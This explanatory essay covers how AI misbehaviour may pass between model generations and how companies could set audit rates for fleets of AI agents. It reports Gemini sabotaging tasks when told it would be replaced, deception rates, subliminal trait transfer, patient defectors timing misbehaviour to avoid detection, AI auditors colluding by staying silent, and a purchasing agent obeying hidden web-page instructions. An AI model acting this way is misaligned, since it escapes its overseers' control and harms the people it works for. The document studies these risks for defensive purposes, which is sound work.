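EleutherAI has checked one of the model's predictions against data. If monitoring improves, a newer audit should find more misbehaviour in an old AI model than earlier audits did. Anthropic's published reports on its models include scores from successive versions of Petri, an automated audit in which one AI system tests another. Scores for the same AI model tend to rise with newer versions of Petri.

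This is modest support, because many other theories also predict that better instruments find more. The AI judges that assign the scores also changed from report to report, so some of the rise may come from stricter judges. A reader raised a similar point about *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, a companion post by David Johnston, who led the work. Johnston agreed that he had assumed the detectors were not becoming less precise, and he suggested separately tracking which findings from older audits are confirmed by newer ones and which are rejected.

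The model also predicts that repeated audits of an old AI model will eventually stop finding more misbehaviour. Developers could then estimate its true rate of misbehaviour and work out how much the original audits missed. Johnston found no such levelling-off in Anthropic's data, which covered only a few recent generations. Such audits will be possible only if developers keep old AI models, the software around them and records of the work those models did.

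The largest weakness is the starting share. EleutherAI chose the leakage rate to make the model reproduce a share of 5% today, so an error in that figure also changes the long-run forecast. If the true share were 1%, the same calculation would give a leakage rate of about 0.012 and a plateau below 4%.

A much lower share is plausible. One of the two main sources for the estimate is an audit of Google's Gemini models, reported in *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026). Gemini misbehaved in 2–3% of simulated tasks that gave it a reason to commit sabotage, but the rate fell close to zero when the researchers made the tasks more realistic and removed nudges to misbehave. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Google DeepMind's account of the work, describes a case in which a model had to summarise a budget that recommended replacing it. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's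 weights cut the sabotage rate from 6.2% to 0.2%. Google DeepMind attributes much of the misbehaviour to overeagerness and says that Gemini doesn't appear to be coherently misaligned. But one of the researchers argues that a model too sensitive to trigger phrases is effectively misaligned, since developers won't manage to avoid every such phrase.

The other source is OpenAI's monitoring of customers' conversations, where the deception rate fell from 4.8% for an earlier model to 1.6% for a later one. Most of those conversations are unrelated to building AI. EleutherAI points out that building AI may be harder than the tasks in either source, and that models cheat more on hard tasks, so the true rate could also be higher.

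Almost none of this misbehaviour propagates itself. *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, EleutherAI's plain-language guide to the model, attributes current uncooperative behaviour almost entirely to leakage and says such traits can't yet survive without human help. The forecast still counts all observed misbehaviour as self-propagating, on the assumption that more of it will become so. If only a tenth does, the long-run uncooperative share is about 1.5%, well below the high-risk line.

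Other simplifications make the forecast too optimistic. Opportunities for misbehaviour to spread may come in bursts, for instance when a new route opens and developers take time to close it. Across many simulated futures with different parameter values, 35% stayed below the 10% line, but this fell to 25 to 29% when the opportunities varied moderately over time. The model also leaves out the harm from false alarms, because it assumes that corrections are never applied to cooperative work.

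The forecast is also smooth only because its parameters stay constant. A trigger shared by all copies of one model could suddenly raise the uncooperative share. Johnston considers the related objection that patient defectors could behave well until they find a valuable opportunity with little risk of detection. He replies that as long as such systems are rare, they would struggle to block the research that could expose them. A system that can sabotage only one in 50 pieces of research probably can't prevent a discovery for long. He presents this argument as plausible, not proven, and it is weakest when many copies share the same hidden goal.

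Even without patient defectors, the observed trend gives only limited warning. In simulations where observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI and human contributions became equal, the chance of staying below the 10% line rose from 35% to 60%. Where it was higher, the chance fell to 29%. But for every safe path there was an unsafe one whose observed rate stayed within two percentage points of it indefinitely. Johnston doesn't put much weight on the outputs as predictions, because leakage and propagation affect them so much and the evidence on both is so weak.

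### How a quirk passed between OpenAI's models

Behaviour can persist from one model to the next without anyone intending it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case, in which its models began to mention goblins and gremlins. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and rose further with GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the reward system tended to score answers higher when they mentioned these creatures.

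That personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. During training, the habit also grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers without the personality. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own answers as training data may have reinforced the habit, and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data used to train GPT-5.5.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Goblins became more common again in that model, even though it never had the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress them. In EleutherAI's terms, the faulty reward was leakage, the reused answers were probably a route of propagation, and the fix came one generation late. A habit of quietly weakening tests would have been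 much harder to notice than the goblins, which users could see.

### Traits hidden in training data

Filtering helps only if developers can recognise what to remove. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes "subliminal learning", in which a "teacher" model passes traits to a "student" through data that seems unrelated to them. The researchers first trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also made it misbehave more broadly. They then had this teacher continue lists of numbers, removed numbers with bad associations such as 666, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest. The student gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of students trained on numbers from well-behaved teachers.

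The effect also appeared with more realistic data. Students trained on the teacher's written reasoning about school mathematics problems gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with under 1% for the controls. The researchers had removed wrong solutions and any reasoning that showed signs of misalignment.

Transmission worked only when teacher and student started from the same model or closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. Suppose a teacher and a student begin with identical weights, and the teacher takes one small training step. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any data, it will not move away from the teacher's change and will almost always move towards it. A developer that trains each new model from scratch with different starting weights may therefore avoid this kind of transmission,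 but one that repeatedly retrains the same base model is more exposed.

Rewriting the data may not remove the trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher model with a favourite animal to paraphrase ordinary text. Student models trained on the paraphrases became up to 19 percentage points more likely to favour that animal, even when the text expressed dislike of it.

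Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of new weights to a model and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their tests with openly available models, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model named wolves as its favourite animal about 50% of the time when given its training system prompt, but only 13% of the time without one. The untrained model did so about 9% of the time.

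Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, used a stronger method that changed the teacher's internal activations directly instead of prompting it. The trait passed to students even when the researchers trained all of the students' weights, so transmission does not require LoRA. It also passed to models that had resisted the earlier method. Students became more likely to produce false or harmful statements, though the probability remained low. However, a teacher whose activations researchers have deliberately altered is unlike one that acquired a fault by accident.

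These experiments measure whether a trait passes from a teacher to one student, often with a dataset produced entirely by that teacher, so they don't estimate m in the invasion condition. Estimating m would require following the trait through several generations, with a realistic mixture of data and the developer's usual corrections. Most of the traits were also simple preferences, a limitation that Cloud and colleagues acknowledge, according to Nature Asia. Nobody has shown subliminal transmission of a plan to sabotage successors.

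### Good behaviour can pass on too

In EleutherAI's model, accidents can turn cooperative work into uncooperative work but never the reverse. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) casts some doubt on this assumption. It reports that the teacher model determines the direction of subliminal transfer while the data determine its size, so a well-behaved teacher may also improve a student model by accident.

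A reverse leak would make a noticeable difference. Suppose a share r of uncooperative work accidentally produces cooperative successors. The simplified steady state becomes

q / (1 − q) = k × (1 − z) / [z + r(1 − z)]

When k is 0.062 and z is 19%, an r of 0.1 lowers the uncooperative share from 21% to about 16%. No one has measured r in AI development.

Developers can also deliberately add good examples to the training text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied what their training text said about AI. The models chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in written scenarios. Those trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding stories and articles about AI systems that behaved badly, about 1% of the text, raised the rate to 51% but had no effect in scenarios that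 the added text did not cover. Adding the same amount about AI systems that behaved well lowered the rate to 9%, and the rate also fell in scenarios that the added text did not cover.

Much of the improvement remained after later training. When prompted to give helpful, honest and harmless answers, the models given good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary models. After the same later training, even the models given bad examples behaved better than the ordinary ones. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to correct. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the results may not hold for agents at work, but they suggest that published accounts of AI misbehaviour harm later models less than good examples help them.

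## Choosing an audit rate from defection, cost and collusion

The best audit rate depends on what happens after an audit catches a defection. If the audit only stops that one action, the company should audit either every action or none. If the company then repairs every copy, a rate in between is usually cheapest. The models below are original illustrations with invented inputs, not established results.

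### When an audit stops only one action

Suppose auditors examine actions before they take effect and stop every defection they recognise, but nobody learns anything from the catch. With the usual symbols, the expected loss per action is

f(1 − ad)h + ac

The first term is the harm from defections that get through, and the second is the cost of the audits. Raising a reduces the harm at a constant rate, fdh, and increases the cost at a constant rate, c. The loss is therefore a straight line in a, and its lowest point is at one end. The company should audit everything if

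f > c / (dh)

and nothing otherwise.

In the complaints department, each false closure costs $20 and auditors recognise 80% of them. If an audit costs one cent, auditing saves money only when f is above the threshold of 0.0625%. At f = 0.1%, the company loses $20,000 a day on a million unaudited actions. Auditing a tenth of them reduces the daily total, including the cost of audits, to $19,400, and auditing all of them reduces it to $14,000. At f = 0.05%, auditing everything would cost $12,000 a day in total, compared with $10,000 for auditing nothing.

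Factories have used a similar rule for decades. In the statistician W. Edwards Deming's version, described on Michel Baudin's blog (2017), a factory divides the cost of inspecting one piece by the cost of accepting a defective one. If the share of defective pieces is above that ratio, the factory should inspect every piece, and otherwise none. Papadakis, a quality engineer, describes manufacturers that saved money by following the rule, although several had to keep inspecting everything indefinitely. The rule assumes the factory continuously monitors its process and keeps out batches made while something was wrong.

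A company with AI agents needs the same safeguard, because it can't know that f is below the threshold without auditing. About 6,000 audits that find no defection would show that f is below 0.0625% in the complaints department. They would cost $60, so even a company that should "audit nothing" can afford a small random sample every day.

Deterrence also changes the answer, because f then falls as a rises and the loss is no longer linear in a. In the earlier inspection game, a committed audit rate of 11% was enough to stop defection entirely. If the complaints agents responded the same way, the company would pay $1,100 a day for audits and lose nothing to defection.

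A mixed policy can also be best when errors spread. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) compare the cost of reviewing an agent's action with the expected harm of leaving it unreviewed. In their example, that harm is 2.5 times as large when reviewers check nothing as when they check nearly everything else. If the harm at nearly full review is 30% of the cost of a review, the straight-line rule leads to no reviews, but under their formula the best policy is to review about 22% of actions. If it is 80% of the cost, the best review rate under their formula is 92%. They acknowledge that nobody has estimated these quantities for real agents.

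Darapaneni and colleagues also suggest a ceiling on spending, based on a result by Gordon and Loeb about information security. Under broad assumptions, the best level of spending on protection never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. Auditing every complaint costs $10,000 a day, which is half the expected loss at f = 0.1%. The ceiling doesn't apply there because Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar buys less protection than the last, whereas every audit in the straight-line model is equally useful.

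### When one catch repairs every copy

Now suppose that auditors examine actions after they take effect, and that the first catch leads to a repair that removes the fault from every copy. On average, 1/(ad) defections occur up to and including that catch. Over M actions, the expected loss is about

h / (ad) + aMc

Raising the audit rate from 1% to 2% halves the number of defections before the first catch. Raising it from 50% to 100% also halves that number, but costs fifty times as much and prevents far fewer defections. The best rate is where a small increase in a adds as much to the cost of audits as it saves in harm:

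h / (a²d) = Mc

which gives

a = √(h / (dcM))

A fleet that takes a million actions a day takes 100 million in 100 days. If each defection costs $10,000, an audit costs one cent and d is 0.5, the best audit rate over that period is 14%. The audits and the expected harm then cost about $141,000 each, because the two terms are always equal at the best rate, and the total is about $283,000.

Repair accounts for almost all of the benefit. If f were 0.1% and audits stopped only what they caught, the company would lose about $501 million over the same 100 million actions, even if it audited all of them.

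The defecting fraction f doesn't appear in the formula for the best rate, but the formula works well only if defections are frequent enough for auditors to catch one well before the M actions are over. With these inputs and a 14% audit rate, auditors make their first catch after an average of 14 defections. If f were one in a million, the fleet would defect about 100 times and the formula would work well. If f were one in ten million, the fleet would defect only about ten times, and the company would lose $100,000 without audits, which is less than the audits alone would cost. The best rate falls to zero when the expected number of defections is below about 20.

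Auditing at half or double the best rate raises the total loss by only 25%. Getting c wrong can be more expensive. An automated check may cost one cent, but if it wrongly flags 1% of honest actions and each false alarm takes $5 to investigate, c is six cents. The best rate then falls to 6% and the total loss rises to about $693,000. If only one catch in four leads to a repair that works, the best rate and the total loss both double.

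A larger fleet needs a lower audit rate but more audits in total. If the number of actions grows a hundredfold, the best rate falls from 14% to 1.4% and the number of audits grows tenfold. This differs from much of inspection theory. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) cites a model in which adding more parties to inspect doesn't change any one party's best strategy, because the parties don't affect each other. That assumption fails for copies of one AI model, since catching one of them protects the rest.

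### Auditors that stay silent

Collusion reduces d to d(1 − κ), where κ is again the chance that an auditor stays silent. If κ is 0.5, the best audit rate in the example rises from 14% to 20%, and the total loss rises from $283,000 to $400,000.

| Chance of silence κ | Best audit rate | Total loss at the best rate | Total loss if the company keeps auditing 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | $283,000 | $283,000 |
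| 0.5 | 20% | $400,000 | $424,000 |
| 0.9 | 45% | $894,000 | $1.6 million |
| 0.98 | 100% | $2 million | $7.2 million |
| 0.999 | 100% | $21 million | $142 million |

A company therefore loses little by overlooking moderate collusion but can lose a great deal by overlooking nearly complete collusion. As κ approaches 1, no audit rate is enough, because auditors report almost nothing however much they examine. Deterrence fails at a lower κ than repair does. At κ = 0.9, the best audit rate for repair is 45%, but deterring defection in the earlier inspection game required a rate of 100%.

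When audits only stop the defections they catch, collusion can lower the best audit rate instead of raising it. With κ at 0.5, the defection rate above which auditing complaints is worthwhile doubles to 0.125%. At f = 0.1%, the company should therefore switch from auditing all complaints to auditing none, because audits that miss most defections cost more than they save.

Better auditors may be a better investment than more audits. The total loss in the repair model depends on c / (d(1 − κ)), which is the average audit cost per reported defection if every audited action were a defection. An auditor that never stays silent is therefore worth up to twice as much per audit as an equally skilled one that stays silent half the time.

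### Harm before anyone can react

The repair model assumes that defection stops at the first catch. In practice the fleet keeps working while staff read the alert, decide what to do and shut it down. If it takes W actions in that time, the extra loss is

f × W × h

This term doesn't depend on the audit rate a, so more auditing doesn't reduce it. In the example with f at 0.1% and an audit rate of 14%, the first catch comes after about 20 minutes. If stopping the fleet takes another hour, 42 more defections occur and cost $417,000, which is more than the audits and the earlier harm combined.

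Correlated defection makes delay in stopping the fleet far more expensive. If a shared trigger makes every instance defect, auditors catch their first defection in about a second. Auditing every action instead of 14% would prevent about 12 defections and save $121,000, while stopping the fleet one minute sooner would prevent 694 and save $6.9 million.

Scheduled reviews have a similar weakness. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page containing hidden instructions to ignore a rival. The agent then places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. Even a perfect reviewer would catch the problem only after all forty orders, whereas a weekly review would catch it after about ten. The agent can spend at most 50,000 rupees per order, which limits the overpayment on the forty orders to about 330,000 rupees even if nobody notices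 the problem.

Limits on what each instance may do reduce h directly. If a defection in the $10,000 example could cost only $1,000, each hour of delay would cost a tenth as much, and the best audit rate would fall from 14% to 4.5%.

A limit on each instance isn't enough for a large fleet, because a million instances that can each lose $1,000 can together lose $1 billion. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes an insurance contract that prices the risk of each action and checks it against a reserve before the action can proceed. The contract adds up the risks of all agents under common control, so an operator can't reduce the charge by spreading the same risk across several sessions or agents. A company could similarly cap its whole fleet's spending at, say, $500,000 an hour, and the cap would hold whether 0.1% of instances defected or all of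 them did.

### Three tasks with different stakes

The table applies these calculations to three tasks, each with a million actions a day. The complaints department accepts a loss of $10,000 a day and keeps the fleet running while developers retrain the model. The payments department stops its fleet after the first catch and accepts an expected loss of $500,000 from each fault, excluding the cost of audits. The backup service accepts a 1% chance of disaster each day.

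| Task | Harm from one defection | Audit rate | Tolerable share of actions that are defections | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing complaints | $20 | 0.5% | 0.05% | The accepted daily loss |
| Making payments | $10,000 | 14% | 0.09% if stopping takes an hour, 0.004% if it takes a day | Reaction time |
| Administering backups | Possible ruin | 100%, before actions take effect | One in a million | Detection probability and the number of dangerous actions |

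The first two audit rates come from the repair formula, with M set to 100 million and c to one cent. For complaints, a 0.5% rate means only 5,000 audits a day, which cost $50. These audits find faults for developers to repair, but stop almost no harm themselves.

The payments department can tolerate slightly more defection than the complaints department, although each defection costs 500 times as much, but only because it stops the fleet within an hour. If stopping takes a day, the tolerable fraction falls by a factor of 24. These figures also assume that f stays constant. A shared trigger that made every instance defect would cost the payments department $417 million in an hour, so the department would also need a cap on total spending.

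The backup service's limit already assumes that auditors recognise 99% of defections, so restricting permissions can raise it more than better audits can. If only 1,000 actions a day could destroy backups, the service could tolerate defection in about 0.1% of them, the same fraction as in the example fleet, at the same 1% daily risk.

These calculations leave out whether the work is worth delegating. Saig and colleagues give an example in which a task is worth 2 to a customer and costs the AI provider 1 to do well. The customer can't tell good work from bad without an inspection that costs another 1, so the customer gains nothing by delegating.

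### Audit budgets for a large fleet

An audit rate also has to fit the number of audits a company can carry out. In *Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees*, Yim (2009) studies how much money a tax collector has to set aside to give every suspicious return a given chance of being audited.

In one example, there are six taxpayers and the target is a 55% chance of auditing a suspicious return. If the collector decides on each return separately, it has to be ready to audit all six. If it always audits 55% of the suspicious returns, it needs capacity for four audits, in case all six are suspicious. But capacity for two is enough if it audits every suspicious return when there are one or two, and picks two at random when there are more. A taxpayer who cheats doesn't know how many other suspicious returns there will be, so their average chance of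 being audited is still 55%.

The saving can be much larger for an AI fleet. Suppose a screen flags about 11,000 of a million actions a day, and the company wants to audit half of the flagged actions. To guarantee that rate even if the screen flagged everything, the company would need capacity for 500,000 audits a day. If instances behave independently, the number of flags hardly changes from day to day, and capacity for about 5,500 audits is enough. But with that smaller capacity, if a shared trigger caused the screen to flag every action, each action would have only about a 0.6% chance of being audited.

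A fixed budget can also make defection self-sustaining. Suppose a screen flags every defection and nothing else, agents defect only if their chance of an audit is below 10%, and the company can carry out 1,000 audits a day. If 1,000 instances defect, auditors examine them all and none of them gains by defecting. If 20,000 defect at once, each has only a 5% chance of an audit, so all of them gain by continuing. The same agents and budget can therefore produce either very little defection or a great deal.

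Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, assume that agents settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the auditor. They find that when the auditor has a fixed budget, there is a threshold below which everyone misreports. When the auditor can instead pay for any number of audits, their near-optimal policy ignores the smallest claims and audits larger ones more often, so that no false claim is much more profitable than another. For example, to keep the expected gain from any false claim at 1 or less when the penalty is 20, an auditor would have to check 10% of claims worth 3 and 20% of claims worth 5.

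An auditor can escape the bad equilibrium. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) explains that a temporary increase in enforcement can have a lasting effect if it tips the system into the equilibrium with few violations. Enforcers without extra capacity can concentrate on one group until its members comply, then move on to the next. In the example, the company could aim its 1,000 audits at 5,000 of the 20,000 defectors, giving each a 20% chance of an audit. Once they stopped defecting, it could turn to the next 5,000. This works only on agents that respond to the risk of an audit.

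Auditors aren't always interchangeable either. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) models auditors who lack the expertise or authority to check some targets. For example, a company with spare code reviewers may still be unable to audit its payments.

### Audit rates in taxation

Tax agencies have faced this problem for much longer and publish their audit rates. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) closed 497,621 audits in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Compliance presence*. It processed 271.4 million tax returns and other forms that year, which implies an overall audit rate of about 0.2%.

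The audit rate is much higher where more money is at stake. For the 2021 tax year, the IRS audited 0.9% of people with incomes of $1 million to $5 million, 3.9% of those with $5 million to $10 million, and 6.6% of those with more. Morgan Lewis' *Corporate Audits Remain High Impact Despite Lower Audit Counts* (2026) reports that corporate income tax returns made up 1.5% of the audits closed in 2025 but about 45% of the additional tax that auditors recommended. That is about $1.6 million per corporate audit, compared with about $30,000 per audit of other returns.

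The IRS also combines expensive audits with cheap automated checks. One programme compares tax returns with reports from employers and other third parties. It closed 987,460 cases in 2025 and led to about $6,000 in additional assessments per case, whereas full audits led to recommendations of about $54,000 each.

More tax audits would probably pay for themselves. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) estimate that an extra dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth of incomes brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people with below-median incomes. Much of this comes from deterrence. Using randomly selected audits, they found that people paid more tax in the years after an audit, and that this added at least three times as much revenue as the audit itself. They also found no sign of diminishing returns. When the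 IRS cut audits by 40% between the 2010 and 2014 tax years, the audits it gave up would have returned more per dollar than the average audit.

By the straight-line rule, the IRS should audit far more returns than it does, but tax revenue is a transfer from taxpayers to the government, so collecting a dollar doesn't prevent a dollar of harm, and audits take up honest people's time. The actual audit rate depends heavily on staffing. According to CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025*, the agency's inspector general found that new audits of individuals fell by 30% that year and attributed the drop in revenue largely to staff cuts.

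An audit rate of 0.2% is a poor guide for AI fleets. Automated monitors can examine an action for a tiny fraction of the cost of a tax audit, and Anthropic reports that its monitors cover every action on the systems it counts. Repairing a model can also correct other instances that defect in the same way, whereas catching one tax evader doesn't correct others who use the same trick.
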